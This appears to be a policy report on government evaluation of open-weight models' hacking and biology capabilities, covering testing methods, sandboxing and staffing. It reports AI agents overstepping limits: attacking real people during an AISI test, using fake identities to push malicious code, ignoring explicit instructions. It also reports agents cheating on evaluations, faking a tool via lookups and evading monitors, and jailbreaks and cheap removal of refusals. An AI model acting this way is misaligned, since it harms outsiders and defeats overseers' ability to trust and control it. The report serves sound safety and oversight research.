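In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested safeguards with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The safeguard results matter less for an open model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

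CAISI's later evaluations convert scores into a lag in months. The method comes from the marking of exams, with models as the students. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and CAISI estimates both quantities from the results of many models on many tasks. It can then look up when American models first reached the same ability. On the resulting scale, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

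By this measure, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, compared with about two months on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept two of them private, so developers couldn't easily train on them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag for hacking alone, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 about as well as one released five months before it. The low token cap doesn't seem to explain these gaps, since the same closed models were still the nearest matches when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

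The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the hacking frontier even when released. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

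Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, takes the wider gap on the network as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. That may be right, but AISI cautions that it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference may matter to attackers, because a better scaffold could help with planning.

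UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before it was due to release the weights. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. In the final stage, it runs code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

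On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the attack, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

The table compares the five evaluations. The lags for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's row are the differences between release dates.

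| Evaluation | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | No figure in months | Prompting |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | Prompting in a standard scaffold |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 for hacking | Prompting in a standard scaffold, refusal training left in |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months for hacking | Prompting, with repeat attempts after refusals |
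| AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No figure in months | Prompting, before the weights were public |

None of the five mentions fine-tuning the open model, so every score is a lower bound on what an attacker with the weights could get. Refusals probably account for little of the difference in hacking. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, and a few repeat attempts got past DeepSeek V4's occasional refusals in AISI's tests. The effect of specialist training is unknown. AISI thinks its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open models because it did no special elicitation, but it can't know that the underestimate is slight without fine-tuning one of them.

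The closed models' scores are lower bounds too, so the lags may be a fair comparison of the models as evaluators ran them. But the lags are less reliable for estimating how long defenders have before open models become as dangerous as today's closed ones. That could happen sooner than the lags imply, because an attacker can retrain an open model freely and usually can't do the same to a closed one.

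AISI has the skills to run such a test. It fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model in its sandbagging game, and in October it published fine-tuning experiments on biological models. But it hasn't yet published work that applies those skills to the largest open models, where they would matter most.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most useful benchmark for that kind of effort comes from OpenAI, whose researchers tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, specialist data, good reinforcement learning software, and a computing budget that could run to seven figures in dollars, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch.

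The team made one version that almost never refused and others trained for biology or hacking. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and built new training data for the skill where it was furthest behind experts. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises and held back the professional-level ones for the final test.

Fine-tuning made a large difference on some tests. On one set of biology questions with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Using extra test-time compute to have many copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help on the two biology tests where the team tried it.

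Overall, the fine-tuned models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. OpenAI released the model after an internal advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

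Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could be. This weakness supports OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because if the rivals were more dangerous than they looked, gpt-oss added less to what attackers already had. But the case for release is weaker because OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also set the threshold and judged the result. The finding also covers only attackers with roughly the resources described, using the techniques of mid-2025. A state with more expertise in biology or hacking might have done better.

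A government could afford to copy the design. At $4 an hour for an H100, $1 million pays for 250,000 hours, or 200 chips for about seven weeks. That is less than 4% of the chips in Britain's Isambard-AI. The expense would be harder to bear for the American center, which has much less money. Both governments would find it harder to match OpenAI's training software and staff than its computing budget.

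### Whether filtered training data protects a model

Outsiders can train away an open model's refusals, so some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the original training data. Mild filtering may do little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as a closed model of similar general ability that was trained without that reduction.

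Stricter filtering looked more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on certain biology topics from the training data and found that the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, far more than other safeguards for open models had withstood. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in a model with 6.9 billion weights would cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to use it.

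In their own experiments, which AISI published in October 2026, the researchers trained specialised models of five sizes to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses in the training data. They then measured how much fine-tuning the models trained without viral proteins needed to catch up.

Filtering worked well until someone fine-tuned the model. In one test, models predicted the effects of mutations. As they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (uncertainty range 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning then restored nearly all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, catching up cost $47 to $79 in computing.

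That cost rose steeply with model size. At the same prices, it works out at about $1 for a model with 150 million weights and $15 for one with 650 million. A 20-fold increase in size, from 150 million weights to 3 billion, raised the cost roughly fiftyfold. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But if the trend continued, restoring a model with 60 billion weights would cost only $2,000 to $4,000, which wouldn't stop a criminal group.

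The study measures how well models handle viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm, and the researchers trained each model only once. Its cost figures leave out the work of finding and preparing data. That work is small for proteins, because most sequences are public, but it could be the main expense in other fields. The filtered models learned little about one family of viruses from data on others, which suggests that restricting access to the data might protect better than filtering alone.

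AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the protection from filtering as "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", and notes that developers have cited filtering to justify open releases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them. Filtering may not remove everything it targets, since Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. An evaluator who tests such a model only as released therefore learns how the filter affects an unskilled user, but very little about what someone could do with the model after spending $80 on training.

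### Tools that agents can rebuild

Some developers of biological tools publish only a paper and keep the weights and code private. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools. Each agent got the training data, along with either the abstract or the full paper, and had 12 hours on one modest chip without internet access. The researchers scored each agent's tool on one main function of the original. They tested four models, two of them open-weight, with three attempts at each task.

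| Original tool | Average score with the full paper, as a share of the original's | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source molecule designer | 99–101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 77–110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear success | $31 |

The open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN, compared with 91% for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores above 100% don't mean that an agent built a better tool, because the agents, unlike the original developers, were working towards that one measure.

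GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original RFdiffusion3 by building a program that only looked up known structures. The researchers caught this by comparing the output with a public database. Memory may also have inflated some results. A language model that read the transcripts found clear or possible signs of recalled details in 24 of the 72 attempts. Of those, 17 were on ProteinMPNN, which is the oldest of the three tools and has public code.

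Even so, a few cheap successes undermine the assumption that developers keep control of a tool as long as they keep control of its weights. The agents were given ready-to-use training data, which was a large advantage, so data may again be the better thing to restrict. State evaluators should probably count a model as downloadable if a downloadable agent can rebuild it for the price of a meal. The researchers also tried to test Claude Fable 5, a closed model, but left it out because it refused the task.

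### Whether testing after release comes too late

One objection to this work is that it can't delay a release, and slow publication adds to the problem. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. The Kimi K3 results came out within days, before the planned release of the weights, but four days is far too short for a fine-tuning study, and Moonshot went ahead with the release.

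AISI replies that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. If open models follow closed ones by 4 to 7 months, tests of today's closed models show roughly what people will soon be able to do without safeguards or monitoring. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, so at that pace open models would match them between August and November. By July, Kimi K3 had already finished the simulated network attack once, though it was far behind on writing exploits.

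The forecast could easily be wrong, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat April's jumps. The lag was also measured only for hacking, and a single company could end it by openly releasing a frontier model. Still, evaluators need to test open models after release to know how long the lag is and whether it is shrinking.

Testing an open model after its release can also be useful, because attackers start on the same day and need time too. An evaluator that spends seven weeks fine-tuning a new open model could warn hospitals and power companies before most criminal groups had got as far. It would have to fine-tune the model for the tasks it considers dangerous and publish the scores from before and after, as OpenAI did with its own open model.

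## Testing dangerous abilities without causing harm

Evaluators need a safe place to run a model that has its safeguards off or has been trained for hacking. They usually use a sandbox, an isolated environment that carries out the model's commands and limits its access to other systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* notes that safe testing gets harder as models become more capable.

Attackers download tools, research their victims and use other companies' services, mostly over the internet. An evaluator trying to match them has good reason to give its agent internet access instead of confining it to a sandbox, but the agent can then attack real people, as AISI's agent did in July 2026.

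### What happened at AISI

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. The models had internet access, and the developers' hacking filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

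In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of the sandbox, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, though agents with correct instructions misbehaved too. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The activity began on Saturday 25 July, and AISI's general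 security monitoring flagged unusual traffic the following Tuesday morning. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

The incident also made the test results less reliable. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created, so those runs were not independent.

Clearer instructions would help but wouldn't be enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from just before the attack, this time in a simulation without internet access. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of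 25 samples. An instruction at the start of the task might work better than one in a summary, but evaluators can't rely on it to protect the public.

### The pause and the repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and spent about two months on repairs, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the cyber-defence arm of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made the three changes promised in August:

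- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify giving an agent access, and finer network controls limit what it can reach.
- **Monitoring.** A system watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the exercise.
- **Test design.** Designers assume that a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could affect. They also check that the intended solution works.

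AISI called this the first phase of the work and resumed most of its evaluations. In November it was still expanding its security work and was giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review. A two-month pause is a serious setback for an evaluator that may have only 30 days with a new model before release.

### When offline tests are online by mistake

A test meant to run without internet access can still cause harm if its isolation is faulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

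Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as serious. Before each run, evaluators would do better to check from inside the sandbox that it is isolated than to search for victims afterwards.

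AISI has done some of this checking. In March 2026 it released a benchmark of agents' ability to break out of sandboxes, and in July it described using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out AISI's name, the identity of one human operator, and part of the institute's research history. Sandboxes therefore also have to limit what an agent can learn about its testers.

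Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some in the industry want to put hacking tests online deliberately. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argued that models were already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intended it. That is a good reason to detect this faster but a poor one to connect more tests, since the people an agent might attack haven't agreed to take part. TNW (2026) points out that the testing company Irregular has an interest in the debate because its own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet.

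### What an offline test loses

An agent without internet access may fail because it can't fetch a tool that any attacker could download. Evaluators can prevent this spurious failure by keeping local copies of common software and documentation. The outside world is harder to replace as a target, because real attackers break in through suppliers and deceive employees. AISI saw an agent attempt a sustained deception of this kind only because it had internet access.

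Evaluators can restore some of this realism offline:

| Set-up | What the agent can do | What the test still lacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network only | Use the tools already installed | Outside tools, information and targets | Low |
| Local copies of software and documents | Fetch most common tools | Recent or obscure material | Storage and regular updates |
| Read-only access to approved sites | Look up current information | Outside targets | Constant upkeep, with some risk of a leak |
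| Working replicas of outside services | Attack suppliers and simulated users | The reactions of real people | A lot of engineering, repeated as the originals change |
| A language model that invents the responses | Try almost anything | Proof that an attack works | Little engineering, but more tokens |

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes AISI's shift from adapted public exercises to custom cyber ranges with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. But in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026), the British government warned that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding.

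Järviniemi and colleagues used the last method in the table to study how often models would repeat the behaviour seen in July. They wrote 100 scenarios and used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulated world. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other six models. A model that recognises the simulation may attack more freely or stop trying, so the evaluator can't tell whether the measured attack rate is too high or too low.

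When a language model plays the target of an attack, its invented responses determine whether the attack succeeds, and they may be wrong. Capability tests therefore need real software running on isolated machines, at least for the parts the agent has to break into. For most hacking tests, local copies of tools and a few good replicas should be enough. Measuring how many people an agent could deceive would require human volunteers.

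### How cheating distorts a score

Even a perfectly isolated test can give a misleading score if the agent cheats. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the task doesn't permit, such as searching online for the solution, attacking a machine that isn't the target, or probing the evaluation software for the answer. In July 2026, a week before AISI discovered the incident, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked had attempted this in AISI's hacking evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

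In one case, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A broken task and an open connection also contributed to the more serious incident later that month.

Suppose an agent finds the flag honestly in 30 of 100 runs, finds it by cheating in 12 and fails honestly in 58. Its score is 42% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, 30% if cheating counts as failure and 34% if the evaluator drops those 12 runs. Without cheating, the agent might have succeeded in all, some or none of them, so its honest score could be anywhere from 30% to 42%. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to close the loophole and repeat those runs.

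A failed attempt to cheat can also hide an ability. An agent that uses up its token budget looking for a leaked answer scores zero on a task it might have solved. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some forms of cheating are themselves evidence of a dangerous ability. Breaking into the computer that runs the test is against the rules, but it takes real hacking skill that a criminal could use. Evaluators learn little about how an agent would do against a real company when it looks up a published solution, because no such solution exists for a real company. They should leave a run that involves a break-in out of the task score but report it separately.

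### Reading the transcripts

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has a language model scan the transcripts, checks that monitor against known examples of cheating, and has staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. As far as AISI knows, no model has cheated successfully in its reported results.

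Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In an earlier case study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had tried 71 hacking tasks ten times. One model did no work in at least 30% of its attempts, repeatedly submitting an apology for not complying instead of an answer. These refusals counted as ordinary failures in its score. Other models gave up partway and asked the user for help, and two barely used their reasoning mode although AISI had set it to "high". These models date from May 2025 or earlier, but evaluators could miss the same kinds of fault in newer ones.

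The researchers first read a sample of failed runs and noted anything odd. They then wrote searches to count how often each problem occurred, and had another language model label messages that a keyword search would miss. Many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. If all of them had been that long, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 4,260 hours, or two and a half working years, to finish.

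Automated monitors also have weaknesses. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Evaluators should therefore also check network records, which show what an agent connected to, whatever explanation it gave.

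### The engineers and systems this takes

A government starting now can reuse much of AISI's software. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which publishes parts of the research systems behind its evaluations. It has also released two tools for analysing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its evaluation tools. But AISI already had its own sandboxing tools and guidelines when the July incident happened, so a new institute can't rely on software alone.

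The evaluator needs a testing network that is separate from its other systems and blocks outside connections by default. It also needs local copies of common tools, a way to stop every run at once, and complete records that staff can search again when they learn of a new problem. Someone outside the testing team should approve any internet access. Tests that use undisclosed software flaws need a separate classified system, because thieves have stolen state hacking tools before.

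Running all this involves four kinds of work:

- building realistic networks and checking that each task is solvable;
- securing the sandboxes and trying to break out of them;
- watching live runs, with the authority to stop them;
- analysing transcripts and measuring what the monitors miss.

Live monitoring may need the most people. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock takes five or six people once leave is included. Automatic blocking could reduce this to an on-call rota, but someone still has to respond quickly at weekends. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes. With two or three people for each of the other jobs, a reasonable minimum is about 11 to 15 engineers. That would have been more than a third of AISI's technical staff in May 2024, and none of these engineers would be doing the elicitation.

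## Recruiting and paying the people who can do it

Besides the engineers who run the testing network, an evaluator needs people who can get the most out of a model and people who can judge whether the result is dangerous. Few specialists can do both. The table gives a rough judgement of how easily a government could find each kind outside the AI companies.

| Role | Work | Supply outside the AI companies |
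|---|---|---|
| Model trainer | Fine-tunes models and runs reinforcement learning | Very scarce for the largest models |
| Agent builder | Writes scaffolds and finds out why runs fail | Moderate, since much of the software is public |
| Attack specialist | Designs realistic tasks in hacking or biology and judges the results | Good, though few also know AI |
| Infrastructure engineer | Secures the sandboxes and watches live runs | Good, but other employers pay well |
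| Statistician | Decides how many attempts to make and how far to trust the score | Good |

Model trainers are the scarcest because people mostly learn to train very large models by doing it, and few organisations outside the AI companies have the chips or the software. A university researcher may be an expert at fine-tuning models with 14 billion weights but never have worked on one with a trillion. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, interviewed people across government, industry and universities and concluded that the leading AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while the US government's teams are mostly small and overstretched.

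Employers organize these roles in different ways. AISI divided its elicitation staff into a group that builds agents and a group that fine-tunes models, according to a copy of a 2025 job advertisement on Jobijoba. In a notice on USAJOBS, the US government's jobs site, CAISI included statistics in a biology job that also required adapting biological models and writing software.

### Staff and money in Britain

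AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, Britain's technology department. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an undated job advertisement under AISI's old name, puts total staff at around 250. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees, which probably counts only technical staff. It also reports £360 million of government funding, which would last about five and a half years at AISI's £66 million a year.

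The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. It gets round the usual civil-service pay scales by adding a "technical allowance" to base salary. In *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advertisement from August 2026, the top level has a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The employer also adds 28.97% of the base salary to the employee's pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

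The institute also has an exemption from the usual hiring rules. Departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, but the law lets the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI's candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 the Commission began a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and recruitment method. AISI had to use several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its appointments. The Commission later raised the number of hires allowed and extended the approach to other organisations.

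The exemption makes hiring faster but doesn't help retain people. It gives access to specialist skills for a fixed period, and the Civil Service Commission (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a 24-month temporary appointment. AISI has also lost senior people. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director, and an interim director was running the institute in May 2026.

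### Staff and money in the United States

The American center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams but gives no headcount. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a center with 184 staff and $84 million a year, or about $456,000 per post including costs other than salaries. At that rate, $10 million would support roughly 22 people. If 11 to 15 of them ran a safe testing environment, only 7 to 11 would remain for elicitation, management and all other work.

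The center also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started on a Monday in April, and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report, says officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. NIST's director has been acting head since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials.

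This does not make the center an attractive employer, and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September. NIST as a whole has lost more than 700 positions since President Trump took office in 2025, according to the news site CyberScoop.

### The same work at two salaries

In early 2026, CAISI and Anthropic advertised for people to test how well AI models can hack. The CAISI job, in NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist*, involved looking for ways to test AI in attacks and explaining the findings to leaders. The Anthropic job, in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, included experiments to "elicit and evaluate autonomous AI cyber capabilities". A later copy of Anthropic's advert, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team*, lists a lower maximum salary. The table also includes AISI's pay bands and a research job from NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*.

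| Post | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, AI research scientist | December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 |
| CAISI, cyber offence specialist | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 |
| AISI, technical staff | August 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) |
| Anthropic, cyber red team | March 2026 | $320,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber red team | Later copy | $320,000–$485,000 |

Anthropic's lowest salary is 62% higher than the most CAISI would pay. The gap in total pay is wider, because AI companies also give staff shares. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. The New York Times reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. At those values, $10,000 of shares from early 2023 could soon be worth as much as $2.25 million, before accounting for dilution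 from new shares.

The American center couldn't match such pay on its present budget. Twenty people on Anthropic's lowest salary would cost $6.4 million, almost two-thirds of the center's annual allocation. LawAI adds that even if the center had the money, federal pay ceilings would probably prevent it from paying such salaries.

But low pay can't fully explain the center's weakness, because AISI's top salary is almost the same as CAISI's and AISI still hired more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is imperfect, since living costs and rival offers are higher in San Francisco, where CAISI has one of its two offices. AISI can also offer some things a company can't, such as early access to several competing companies' models. According to The New York Times, many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". People who make that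 choice are probably not representative of all specialists, since model trainers give up the most money by joining. A team that relies on people accepting a pay cut may therefore be weakest at fine-tuning.

### Barriers besides pay

Governments that hire slowly lose candidates who already have other offers. LawAI found that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. These delays matter more when staff leave often. If each person stays two years and a replacement takes three to six months to arrive, the post is empty 11% to 20% of the time, not counting the weeks a new hire needs to learn the tools.

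Citizenship rules reduce the number of candidates further. The American center hires only US citizens, which excludes a large share of the AI experts who live in the country. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors their visas. An American, Xander Davies, leads its red team, which attacks models' safeguards. AISI does have some restrictions, such as a biosecurity post listed on the Effective Altruism jobs site that is open only to UK nationals.

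Security clearance adds another wait. LawAI estimates that a US clearance takes several months for secret material and six months to over a year for the most closely held intelligence. Past drug use can disqualify applicants or put them off. In Britain, clearance depends on how long someone has lived in the country. AISI's August advertisement says applicants should normally have lived there for five years to get the level of clearance it required. Its careers page gives two or more years for the same level and ten or more for the highest. Someone who has just moved from San Francisco might therefore be able to test released models but not use a classified software flaw. Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving new staff unclassified work while they wait for clearance.

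Shares are a harder problem because the people who know most about a company's models often own part of the company. A tester who holds its shares could lose money by reporting that its new model is dangerous. NIST requires new technical staff to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after. The usual remedies are to sell the shares or avoid work that affects the company. Selling is unattractive to someone who plans to work in government for only a year or two. Avoiding such work means that a former Anthropic engineer can't help test Anthropic's models, which may be why the government hired them. Restrictions on later jobs can also last much longer than a short period in government.

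Burns's removal adds a political risk. If people can lose a government job within a week because they used to work at a company that has fallen out with the government, those with the most relevant experience have good reason not to apply. Even ordinary staff at the American center may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies that keeping them advances the public interest.

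### What the proposed remedies would do

AISI's experience is good evidence that a special hiring authority can help, but the American center already has one. NIST advertised its technical posts in early 2026 under "direct-hire authority", which lets it skip the usual ranking of candidates when there is a "severe shortage". By September the center was not hiring under any authority. Congress could follow LawAI's suggestion and create a new route for AI specialists, but the center couldn't use that route without money for salaries.

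Secondments let someone work for the government while still employed by another organisation. Under the main American scheme, the government and the home employer can split the cost, but for-profit companies, where most of the model trainers work, are excluded. LawAI suggests admitting them with safeguards. For capability testing, the exclusion seems sensible, because a company's employee would have a reason to test its models less rigorously and would learn secrets from its rivals' models. Universities and non-profits such as METR are safer sources, although they have few people with experience of the largest models.

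IFP proposes sending government staff into the companies instead. Evaluators could learn how a company's engineers train and run their models and bring that skill back, which would help with the role that is hardest to fill. The host company might hire them away, so the government would need to rotate people and accept that some will leave.

A reserve of outside experts could help with work that comes in bursts. LawAI proposes a national corps of specialists who already have clearances, train together and can join the government for short periods in a crisis. Reservists could also help with 30-day tests before a model's release, which are often easier to predict than crises. They would have to know the evaluator's scaffolds and tasks beforehand, or they would spend much of the month learning them. Those who worked for AI companies would have the same conflicts of interest as secondees, and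 their employers might also need them in a crisis and refuse to release them. A reserve therefore works best alongside a permanent team that keeps the tools ready.

The $84 million budget would help most, because it would bring the American center roughly level with AISI. Paying all 184 people the current maximum salary would cost about $36 million, leaving $48 million for benefits, computing and everything else. If federal pay limits allowed it, the budget could in principle cover Anthropic's lowest salary for everyone, which would cost $59 million. IFP calls the $84 million a minimum, but it wants the center to do much besides testing, so elicitation would occupy far fewer than 184 people. More money would also leave open who runs the center and whether the White House would let that person stay.

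### Whether AI agents can replace staff

If AI agents can do most of this work, a government might need only a small team. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the humans. Anthropic has also found that its models speed up AI training more than people do in the same amount of time. This task is close to the work of a model trainer, the hardest specialist for a government to hire. Agents can also write scaffolds, prepare training data and read transcripts, and AISI now looks for recruits willing to use agents in their daily work.

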